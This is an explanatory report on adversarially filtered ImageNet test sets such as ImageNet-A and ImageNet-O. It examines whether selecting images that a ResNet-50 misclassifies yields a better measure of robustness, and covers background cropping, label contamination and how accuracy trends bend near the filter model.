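# Adversarially filtered versions of ImageNet: whether they improve robustness testing and training

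## What it means to filter a benchmark against models

To build a dataset by adversarial filtering, researchers gather labeled examples, run one or more trained models on them, and discard the examples the models get right. A model used this way is called a filter model, and the remaining examples are called survivors. In image recognition, much of this work centers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used to train and compare image classifiers since about 2010. Advocates of filtering want a harder test that better shows whether a classifier can handle unfamiliar pictures, and some also want better training data.

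### ImageNet and its shrinking error rate

ImageNet holds about 14 million images, sorted under nearly 22,000 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Most comparisons of classifiers use a subset, ImageNet-1K, from the annual ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers withheld (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). No class contains another, but some are very similar, and 120 are dog breeds.

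The organizers collected the pictures by entering class names, in English and in translation, into image search engines. Paid crowd workers then compared each candidate with a definition of the class and voted on whether the picture contained the object. Each image received exactly one label, even if it also showed other objects.

Classifiers are commonly scored by top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's best guess matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among its five best guesses. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports both as error rates and uses the ImageNet validation images as the test set for most of its experiments. In this report, standard accuracy means top-1 accuracy on those validation images. When a harder test set covers fewer than 1,000 classes,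 standard accuracy is measured only on the matching classes.

The competition's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error on the same task at about 5%. By 2017 there was little improvement left to measure, and the organizers retired the classification track.

ImageNet classification looks closer to solved when measured by top-5 error than by top-1 error. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The best had a top-1 accuracy of 88.3%, and a plain ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, had 76.1%. Problems with the labels account for some of the remaining gap. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the validation set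 and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. They write that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

By the late 2010s, classifiers had less and less room to improve on ImageNet, and researchers suspected that its images were too easy. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) complained that ImageNet test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and that classifiers can get many of them right for the wrong reasons.

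### Cows on grass

A classifier can be right for the wrong reason. In the usual example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier that has learned to detect grass will often label them "cow" correctly without having learned much about cows. Grass is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule built on such a feature a shortcut.

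The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial recognition service on three photographs. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were about water, sand and the absence of people, and none named an animal. For the third picture, also by the water, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

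The same paper has stronger evidence than three photographs. Beery and colleagues collected 57,868 images from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on pictures from some of the cameras. It misclassified 19% of the animal images taken by those cameras on other days, and 41% of those taken by cameras not used in training, even though these showed the same kinds of animal in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new cameras was still more than double. The scenery was therefore part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

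A difference of this kind between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Shortcuts tend to stay hidden until one occurs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a toy network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. A test set with the old arrangement cannot distinguish a rule about position from a rule about shape, however many pictures it has. ImageNet's validation images can have the same limitation, because they come from the same collection process as its training images.

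Filtering is meant to avoid this problem without anyone having to list the cues in advance. Suppose a collection has 1,000 cow photographs, 900 of them on grass, and a classifier answers "cow" only when it detects grass. It scores 90%. If we use it as the filter model and remove every photograph it classifies correctly, 100 remain, and it scores zero on them. A classifier that recognizes cows by their shape might score 95% on the full collection, a lead of only 5 points, and 90% on the remaining photographs, a lead of 90 points. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once the images that can be classified by simple cues are removed, a model has to use more robust features to do well on the rest.

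This reasoning has a weak step, because you can't tell from a correct answer how the model reached it. Filtering also removes pasture photographs in which the model recognized the cow itself. The remaining photographs will include cows on beaches, but also cows half hidden behind a barn, cows only a few pixels in size, and horses mislabeled as cows. A second classifier that relies on fences instead of grass could beat the first one on the 100 remaining photographs while being no better at recognizing cows.

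According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good test under distribution shift must involve a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for most current models. Adversarial filtering directly targets the last requirement. Whether the remaining images also have a clear right answer depends on how carefully people check them afterwards.

### Selecting pictures without altering them

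The word "adversarial" has an older and better-known use in this field, for images changed to fool a classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a method that computes how the classifier's error would respond to a change in each pixel value, then shifts every value by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. The change is too small to see, but in the standard example it made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, label a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adds that an image changed this way probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene.

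Adversarial filtering selects images that a model fails on, without changing their pixels. The images are photographs or, in some later datasets, pictures produced by an image generator. Hendrycks and colleagues call images selected this way natural adversarial examples.

The distinction matters in practice because resistance to one kind of difficulty is a poor predictor of resistance to the other, so a researcher who cares about unfamiliar photographs has reason to test on them directly. Taori and colleagues separate synthetic shifts, which modify existing images, from natural ones, which use unmodified images. Among the models they studied other than ordinary ImageNet-trained classifiers, robustness to pixel-level attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For robustness to corruptions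 such as noise and blur, the correlation was 0.24.

The candidate images can come from an existing dataset or a new pool. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) filters existing datasets with AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the examples whose labels simple classifiers predict most reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered a new pool to make ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. They needed new images because the ImageNet test set is too small. Each class has 50 validation images, so a model that is right nine times in ten would have left an average of five per class, and some classes would have had none.

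Filtering a new pool of images yields plenty of hard ones, but it makes a drop in accuracy harder to interpret. The filter may have caused the drop, or the photographs may differ from ImageNet's because they came from other websites and years. Researchers would have to score the same models on an unfiltered sample of the new pool to separate these explanations. Filtering an existing dataset avoids this problem because the source stays fixed, but it can only make the dataset smaller.

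Filters also differ in how many examples they remove. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, earlier work on language datasets removed only the easiest examples. Their filter also removes examples of medium difficulty and keeps only the hardest, so the remaining examples should be much further from the original distribution.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Papers on filtered datasets tend to make several claims in one breath. Le Bras and colleagues, for instance, argue that spurious biases inflate benchmark scores, that filtered datasets can serve as "upgraded benchmarks", and that models trained on filtered data generalize better to data from elsewhere. It helps to pull three claims apart:

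- Survivors are harder.
- Accuracy on survivors measures robustness better than accuracy on the unfiltered images does.
- Training on survivors makes models more robust.

The claim that filtered examples are harder is true by construction for the filter model. For any other model it has to be tested, and the result can change quickly. Taori and colleagues give the example of Swag, a filtered test of commonsense reasoning in text. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%, so the examples had been hard for one generation of models. An example can also be hard because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that selecting images by model failure raises the share of wrong labels in vision benchmarks, since a model that correctly identifies a mislabeled picture is marked wrong and the picture stays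 in.

Low scores alone don't support the second claim, that the images left after filtering measure robustness in general. A set of badly blurred photographs would be harder than ImageNet, but it would mostly measure tolerance of blur. Evidence that models that do well on the remaining images also do better on other shifted data than their standard accuracy predicts would support the claim.

Low test scores on a filtered dataset are not evidence that the dataset is good for training. A dataset without ordinary cow images might expose a classifier that relies on grass, yet be poor for training a new classifier to recognize cows. The relevant experiment trains one model on the images left after filtering and another on a random sample of the same size, because discarding data usually lowers accuracy by itself. It then compares the two models on images used in neither filtering nor training.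 A comparison with a model trained on all the data is also useful, because that is the model a practitioner would otherwise use.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues supply the usual definition of "by more than their standard accuracy already predicts." They start from two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the tests while the first model's drops only five, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust. A measure of robustness has to account for standard accuracy because a model that is better at ImageNet will usually be better at other photographs as well.

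They do so with a baseline, β(x), the accuracy on the shifted test that one would expect from a model whose standard accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. To find β, Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, meaning models trained only on ImageNet-1K and without any technique aimed at robustness. They converted both accuracies to a logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), plotted them against each other, and fitted a straight line. The logit scale stretches the ends of the range, so a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 55%. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

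A model's effective robustness, ρ, depends on the baseline set by standard models as well as on the size of its own drop. If standard models with 80% and 90% on the ordinary test typically scored 70% and 80% on the shifted one, the first imaginary model would have an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4. If they typically scored 75% and 76%, both imaginary models would have an effective robustness of zero, despite their very different drops.

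Positive effective robustness is also no guarantee that a technique is worth using, because a technique can raise ρ while making the model worse on both tests. Relative robustness covers this case. For a model f′ made by applying some technique to a model f,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

which is just the gain or loss on the shifted test. The two measures do come apart in practice. On a test that takes the worst prediction among neighboring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist pixel-level attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet among the ResNet-50 versions relative robustness averaged −8.5 points: the untreated network was more accurate on the shifted test all the same. A useful technique should come out positive on both measures.

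Applying these measures to a filtered test set takes care. Having no accuracy gap is a sensible ideal only if the shifted images are about as answerable as the standard ones, so Taori and colleagues restricted their natural shifts to test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed. Selecting images that a model gets wrong works against this condition, because it favors images that nobody could label. The baseline is also less reliable, because a filter model scores at or near zero on the images that pass its own filter, whatever its standard accuracy. Another model with the same standard accuracy but different mistakes will score higher and have a higher ρ, even if it would do no better on photographs that the filter had not picked.

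## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O: images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues built two test sets using ResNet-50 networks as filter models. ImageNet-A consists of photographs of ImageNet objects that the networks misclassify. ImageNet-O consists of photographs of things that are supposed to fall outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one of them. According to their paper, nobody had collected an image dataset by adversarial filtering before.

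### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

For ImageNet-A, the researchers first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), products that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), vague categories ("spiral"), things that usually appear in the background ("valley"), and classes that tend to overlap ("bee", "bee house" and "honeycomb").

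They then downloaded photographs for each class, using the labels and tags that users had supplied. The sources included the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify pictures of wildlife.

Two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K filtered the photographs. One was trained further on the 200 classes alone, while the other kept its original 1,000 outputs, of which only the matching 200 counted. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. A photograph was removed if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. The confidence limit excludes near misses, where the correct class came a close second.

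Some mistakes, such as confusion between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others. To keep the errors varied, Hendrycks and colleagues made a shortlist with at most 15 images for each pairing of a true class with a particular wrong answer. From it they picked 7,500 clear images by hand, each showing the labeled object and no object from another of the classes. Graduate students memorized the list of classes to do the selection, which took several months for the two datasets.

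For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, about 11%. The cap on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452, and people chose 80 of them. Basart, a coauthor of the paper, writes in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that the team might review over 1,000 images for a single class.

ImageNet-A is therefore not a random sample of what a ResNet-50 gets wrong. The paper notes that hundreds more dragonflies would have been good enough to include, so the final 80 reflect the time available as well as the quality of the pictures. The cap of 15 images per wrong answer also changes the mix, because the 1,452 shortlisted dragonflies must cover at least 97 wrong classes, however rare some of those mistakes are in practice. Accuracy on ImageNet-A is useful for comparing classifiers on hard pictures, but it doesn't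 measure how often a classifier would fail on photographs from Flickr or iNaturalist.

### The first scores

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch and not used in the filtering classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Guessing at random among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on ImageNet images from the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

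They next looked for ways to raise the score. The upper part of the table covers different ways of training the same ResNet-50 design, and the lower part covers changes to the design itself.

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| with AugMix | 3.8% |
| with Cutout | 4.4% |
| with Mixup | 6.6% |
| with CutMix | 7.3% |
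| with pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes, slightly lowered accuracy. Data augmentation alters the training images to give the network more variety. AugMix blends several altered versions of an image, Cutout hides random patches, Mixup averages pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. The best of these four methods raised accuracy by about five points. Repainting the training images in the style of artworks, which makes texture a less reliable clue, added only 0.13 points, although it greatly improves accuracy on artificially corrupted images.

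Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which is nearly the whole ImageNet collection, gained more than nine points. Changing the architecture helped even more. Unlike the other networks, DeiT-base is a vision transformer, which doesn't use convolutions. It was trained only on ImageNet-1K, but its training included Mixup, so the architecture may not account for all of the improvement.

Later classifiers scored much higher than this. These scores are raw accuracies, so a higher score is a gain in relative robustness but not necessarily in effective robustness.

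### Do the failures carry over to other networks?

Networks other than the two filter models fail too. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, VGG-19 scored 2.11% and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, scored 1.77%. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize this result. They argue that image classifiers must share weaknesses, because other designs should have coped if the photographs had only exposed a quirk of the two ResNet-50s. The result was not guaranteed, because in one language dataset BERT's errors had not reliably carried over to GPT-1, a weaker model.

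Basart defines this "transfer" as an unseen model performing, on average, comparably to the filter model and not significantly better. The older convolutional networks fit that definition well. DeiT-base, with 28.2% accuracy, does not, although the paper describes the images as transferring to vision transformers too. The images are still hard for DeiT-base, which fails on 72% of them, a far higher share than an ordinary classifier gets wrong in the ImageNet validation set.

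The networks might fail on the same images because they learned the same misleading patterns from the same training photographs, or because the object is so small or well hidden that almost any system would struggle. Either cause would lower all the networks' scores, but only the first would be a meaningful weakness of the classifiers.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the training data explained the low accuracy. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes, before training it on ImageNet-1K, and it scored 1.56%. But that network still learned the 1,000 classes from ImageNet's photographs, so it could have learned the same shortcuts. The 90% estimate for people is better evidence that the images are not simply too hard. It would be more convincing if it had come from people outside the project, who had not spent months learning the classes and choosing clear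 pictures.

The paper also describes what seemed to cause the errors, based on a review of tens of thousands of candidate images. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These are spurious cues, like grass for cows. Other mistakes had little to do with the background. Networks mistook thin radiating lines for harvestmen, which are spiderlike animals with long legs, and confused digital clocks with keyboards. They labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", among other things. The paper doesn't report how many images show each kind of error.

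### A large shift with two possible sources

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how far ImageNet-A lies from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, one runs both sets of images through an Inception network, an image classifier whose internal features serve here as a description of each picture. For each set one then takes the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

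FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same means and covariances have a distance of zero.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between ImageNet's validation and test sets, which were collected the same way, is 0.99. The FID between ImageNet-A and the validation set is 50.40, and between ImageNet-A and the test set it is 50.25. Some of this gap may be due to sample size, because FID tends to be higher for smaller samples and ImageNet-A has only 7,500 images. But the gap is large enough to be good evidence of a large distribution shift.

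However, this distance doesn't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the new image sources. Separating them would require an unfiltered sample of the same downloads, with as many images per class as ImageNet-A and the same hand-checking for clear, single-object pictures. The distance from ImageNet to this sample would measure the effect of the new sources, and the distance from the sample to ImageNet-A would measure the effect of the filter.

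The dragonfly numbers provide a small part of that comparison. The filter removed 89% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs, so for each of those, at least one network either got some crop right or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. That is a lenient standard, and accuracy on a single crop would have been lower. Even so, most of iNaturalist's dragonflies were within a ResNet-50's abilities, so the change of source alone can't have brought its accuracy close to zero. The filter must have caused much of the drop, at least for this class.

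### Cutting away the background

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) examined the spurious-cue explanation more directly in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They compared stingrays and red foxes in the two datasets and noticed that the ImageNet-A pictures had more cluttered and unusual backgrounds, such as stingrays lying on the shore instead of swimming. The animals also usually took up less of the picture. The researchers suspected that backgrounds accounted for many of the errors.

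As a first check, the researchers ran Grad-CAM on 100 random ImageNet-A images. This method highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. The network, a ResNeXt-50, got 6 of the 100 right. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted area didn't overlap the object. In one case, the network called a stingray a volcano with 88% confidence, and the highlighting fell on the surroundings. The researchers judged the overlap by eye, and a heat map is only a rough guide to what a network relies on, so this check was more a reason to run an experiment than a result in itself.

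The main experiments varied how much background reached the classifier. The first used object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. The detectors were trained on ImageNet images with boxes around the objects, and the label of the most confident detection was taken as the answer for the whole picture. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31% on ImageNet-A. The same network as a plain classifier scored 5.85% at its usual input size and 7.43% at the detector's higher resolution. The best combination, built on the much stronger EfficientNet-B7, reached 53.95%, up from 44.70% without detection.

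A detector has advantages besides ignoring the background, such as extra training on where objects are. Li and colleagues therefore also had ten volunteers draw a box around the labeled object in every ImageNet-A image. They dropped 127 images because these showed objects from several classes or the volunteers couldn't find the labeled object even when told what it was. They then cropped the remaining 7,373 images to the boxes and tested ordinary classifiers on them, without training the classifiers further.

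| Classifier | Whole image | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

The AdvProp training method adds pixel-level adversarial examples to the ordinary training images. Every classifier in the table improved by more than 11 points, and the ResNeXt-101 improved by 29.

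However, cropping both removes the background and enlarges the object, because the crop is stretched to fill the network's input. Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects for the ResNet-50. They sorted the crops by size and gave each group to the network at close to the object's size in the original picture, then at twice that size.

| Object's larger dimension, as a share of the image | Images | Accuracy at about original size | Accuracy at double size |
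|---|---|---|---|
| over 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| under 1/16 | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94% | 27.03% |

Removing the background without enlarging the object raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from zero to 16.94%. Li and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to the background and the further rise to 25.17% mainly to the larger object. If so, the background accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement.

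The filter forced the starting score to zero, which exaggerates the effect a little. Retraining alone raised the score to 2.17%, and the higher-resolution version in this study reached 3.91% with the background still in place, but a gain of 17 points is much larger than either. A more serious problem is that the study has no control. Cropping might also help on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and Li and colleagues don't report how much. We therefore know that backgrounds hurt classifiers on ImageNet-A, but not how much more than on ordinary pictures.

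The table also shows that spurious cues don't explain all of the failures. In 2,140 images the object already spanned more than half of the picture, and the ResNet-50 still got 88% of them wrong after the rest was cut away. Across the whole set, it got three quarters of the enlarged crops wrong. Something about the objects themselves, such as an odd pose or a partly hidden body, must account for many of these failures. Low resolution explains the failures on another 986 images, where the object spanned at most an eighth of the picture, which is 28 pixels or fewer at the network's usual input size.

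Cropping can also correct errors that were not caused by a spurious cue in the background. If pug and basketball are both ImageNet classes, a picture of a pug beside a basketball has two correct labels, and a network that predicts "basketball" is not relying on a shortcut. Cropping out the basketball would still correct the recorded error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that surroundings contribute to the errors than that the filter isolates images in which learned associations mislead the network.

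Li and colleagues then built ImageNet-A-Plus, a version of the dataset with less background. They discarded images with very small objects, removed the crops that a ResNet-50 could now recognize, and recropped the rest so that each object filled about as much of the picture as is normal for its class in ImageNet. The remaining 3,286 images have been through a ResNet-50 filter twice. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on them, compared with 35.48% on the uncropped versions.

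They also tested people on this set. Four volunteers studied examples of the 200 classes, and the two who scored at least 90% on ordinary validation images then took a test of 600 images, scoring 79.5% and 76.7%. Both were right on 384 images, and neither was right on 47. They did clearly better than the best network, which suggests that people can recognize much of what a classifier gets wrong here. But they did worse than on ordinary images, and the networks also tended to do worse on the images that the people missed. With only two people the numbers are rough, but they suggest that the images left after filtering are not difficult only for machines.

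### ImageNet-O and confidence about the wrong things

ImageNet-O instead tests out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing pictures that belong to none of a classifier's classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes assigns one of them even to these pictures, so detecting them lets a system decline to answer or ask a person. The standard baseline measures the classifier's confidence as the highest probability it assigns to any class, and flags a picture as out-of-distribution if that confidence is low.

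To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, and removed everything belonging to ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. They kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. They wanted subjects that a model could easily mistake for one of the classes, such as *Tyrannosaurus rex*, since ImageNet-1K includes triceratops. Earlier tests had used textures, scenes or random noise, which differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their subject. ImageNet-O avoids the main ambiguity of ImageNet-A because its images were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K.

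The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR. The detector ranks all the images from most to least likely to be outsiders. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that are outsiders, and recall is the share of all outsiders found so far. The AUPR summarizes precision over all levels of recall. The test combines 2,000 outsiders with 10,000 ordinary images, which are the validation images of 200 selected classes, so a random ranking would have a precision of 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.67%, which is the chance level.

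On ImageNet-O, a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance, and DeiT-base scored 24.8%. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its score to 21.86%, although ImageNet-21K overlaps with ImageNet-O's images.

The ResNet-50's result follows largely from how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images. They selected outsiders that the model classified with high confidence, then evaluated a detector that relies on that confidence. Selecting images this way can distort comparisons between detection methods. Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of the outsiders in an unfiltered pool, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we remove everything the first one catches, it scores zero on what remains, while the second still catches 70%. The second looks far better only because we used the first to filter the pool.

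The alternatives did not benefit from this advantage in the original experiments. A network with an extra output trained to estimate its own confidence scored 14.3%. The ResNet-50 stayed at 16.2% when it was also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. A method called MaxLogit, which uses the network's largest raw output before conversion into probabilities, was slightly worse than the baseline across more than ten models. Basart reports in another chapter of his dissertation that MaxLogit greatly outperforms strong baselines in other large-scale tests, so a researcher who had tested only on ImageNet-O would have drawn a different conclusion about it. One possible reason for the difference is that an image with an extremely high probability for one class often also has a high raw output, so the filter handicaps MaxLogit as well as the baseline.

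Comparisons between networks have the same difficulty, because they may favor networks whose confidence differs from that of the ResNet-50 used to choose the images. The ranking also depends on the measure. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) used the baseline confidence score to compare a range of architectures on ImageNet-O. A Dual Path Network had the best AUPR, while a ResNet-101 wrongly accepted the smallest share of out-of-distribution images when the detector accepted 95% of ordinary images.

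### Outsiders that were not outsiders

Images in ImageNet-O are supposed to contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this by inspecting 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets for out-of-distribution detection. Leaving aside unclear cases, they found an object from one of those classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O sample.

Some of these errors come from the class names. ImageNet-22K has a class for analytical balances, and ImageNet-1K has one for scales. Pickles count as outside ImageNet-1K, but "cucumber" is one of its classes. Deleting the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K doesn't remove such overlaps, because ImageNet-22K also contains broader and narrower versions of the same concepts. In this and other test sets, a photograph can also include an ImageNet-1K object incidentally. For example, a photograph of a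 table knife may also show a plate, which is one of the 1,000 classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found this problem in 20% to 53% of the images in the five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, with ImageNet-O at the bottom of that range. Selecting for high confidence could make the problem worse, since a network may be confident that a picture shows a scale because it does show one, but the hand selection may have offset this effect. The audit also counted objects from all 1,000 classes, while the original evaluation uses classifiers for only 200, so the share of images wrongly treated as outsiders could be lower in that evaluation.

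These images especially penalize better models. A strong classifier that recognizes the oranges behind a flying fox reports high confidence and is marked wrong for accepting an out-of-distribution image, while a weaker one that misses the oranges reports low confidence and is marked right. If a fifth of the images labeled out-of-distribution contain a real ImageNet object, a perfect detector would accept that fifth and be marked wrong each time.

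Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination on four popular test sets by removing the contaminated images and re-evaluating the same vision transformer. The rate of wrongly accepted out-of-distribution images fell substantially, in some cases by more than half. It fell further for a detector based on the network's internal features than for the plain confidence score, so the contaminated images had made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

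The researchers who built NINCO as a replacement concluded that no automatic filter could produce a set that was both clean and difficult, because such a filter would need a detector that had already solved the problem. They inspected every picture themselves and kept 5,879 images in 64 classes. They saw a vision transformer's top five guesses beside each picture, but used them only as a reminder of which of the 1,000 classes to look for.

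## How later classifiers scored on ImageNet-A

The networks that Hendrycks and colleagues first tested on ImageNet-A scored between about 1% and 28%. Taori and colleagues included ImageNet-A in a much larger study of 204 ImageNet classifiers and plotted each model's score against its standard accuracy on the same 200 classes.

### The knee at ResNet-50

When models' ImageNet-A accuracy is plotted against their standard ImageNet accuracy, the trend bends sharply at the standard accuracy of a ResNet-50, the architecture used to filter the images. Taori and colleagues call this bend a "knee". Models below it score close to the chance level of 0.5% on ImageNet-A. Above it, each extra point of standard accuracy comes with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

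For the less accurate networks in the table below, ImageNet-A accuracy barely rises as standard accuracy improves. The standard accuracies come from Taori and colleagues and here cover all 1,000 classes. The ImageNet-A scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Network | Standard accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.77% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2% | 1.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 1.15% |
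| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 2.63% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 1.87% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 2.16% |

Standard accuracy rises by 18 points from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, but the ImageNet-A score rises by less than half a point. ResNet-18's standard accuracy is 13 points higher than AlexNet's, yet its ImageNet-A score is slightly lower. The two papers may have tested different copies of some networks, but that could hardly have hidden a sizable trend.

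Test sets that were not filtered against a model show no such bend. On ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure, a straight line on the logit scale accounts for practically all the variation among standard models (r² = 1.00). The fit is nearly as good (0.95) on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Models lose less accuracy on these sets than on ImageNet-A, but later models recover it slowly. One of the strongest networks in the study, an EfficientNet-L2 trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend.

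The bend also makes it harder to measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. That prediction normally comes from one straight line, but a single line through the ImageNet-A results would run above the points near the bend and below them at both ends. The curve's shape alone would then make a ResNet-50 seem to lack robustness and make AlexNet and the best networks seem very robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted one line to the models below the ResNet-50's accuracy and another to those above it.

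Measured against this two-piece baseline, techniques meant to make a ResNet-50 more robust had little effect on its ImageNet-A results. Effective robustness on ImageNet-A was almost uncorrelated with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur (0.02) or to pixel-level attacks (−0.12).

The upper line is so steep that its predictions are imprecise. The 200 classes have 10,000 validation images in total, so a standard accuracy near 93% has a sampling error of about half a point either way. The line rises 8 points on ImageNet-A for each point of standard accuracy, so the predicted ImageNet-A score is uncertain by at least 4 points either way. A model that scores a few points above the line may not be unusually robust.

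### Two equally accurate models, 25 points apart

Taori and colleagues explain most of the knee as a product of the filtering itself. A small example shows how that can happen.

Suppose two models classify the same 10,000 images. Each misses 2,400, for an accuracy of 76%, and 1,800 of the misses are the same images. We use the first model as the filter model and keep only the 2,400 images it missed, so it now scores 0%. The second model misses the 1,800 shared images and gets the other 600 right, so it scores 25%. The filter has removed the 600 images that only the second model missed. If we filtered with the second model instead, the two scores would swap.

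These two models make very similar mistakes, with the second missing three quarters of the images the first misses. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second model would miss about 24% of those images and score about 76% on the filtered set. Even with this much overlap, the two models' scores differ by 25 points after filtering, although they are equally accurate on the original pool.

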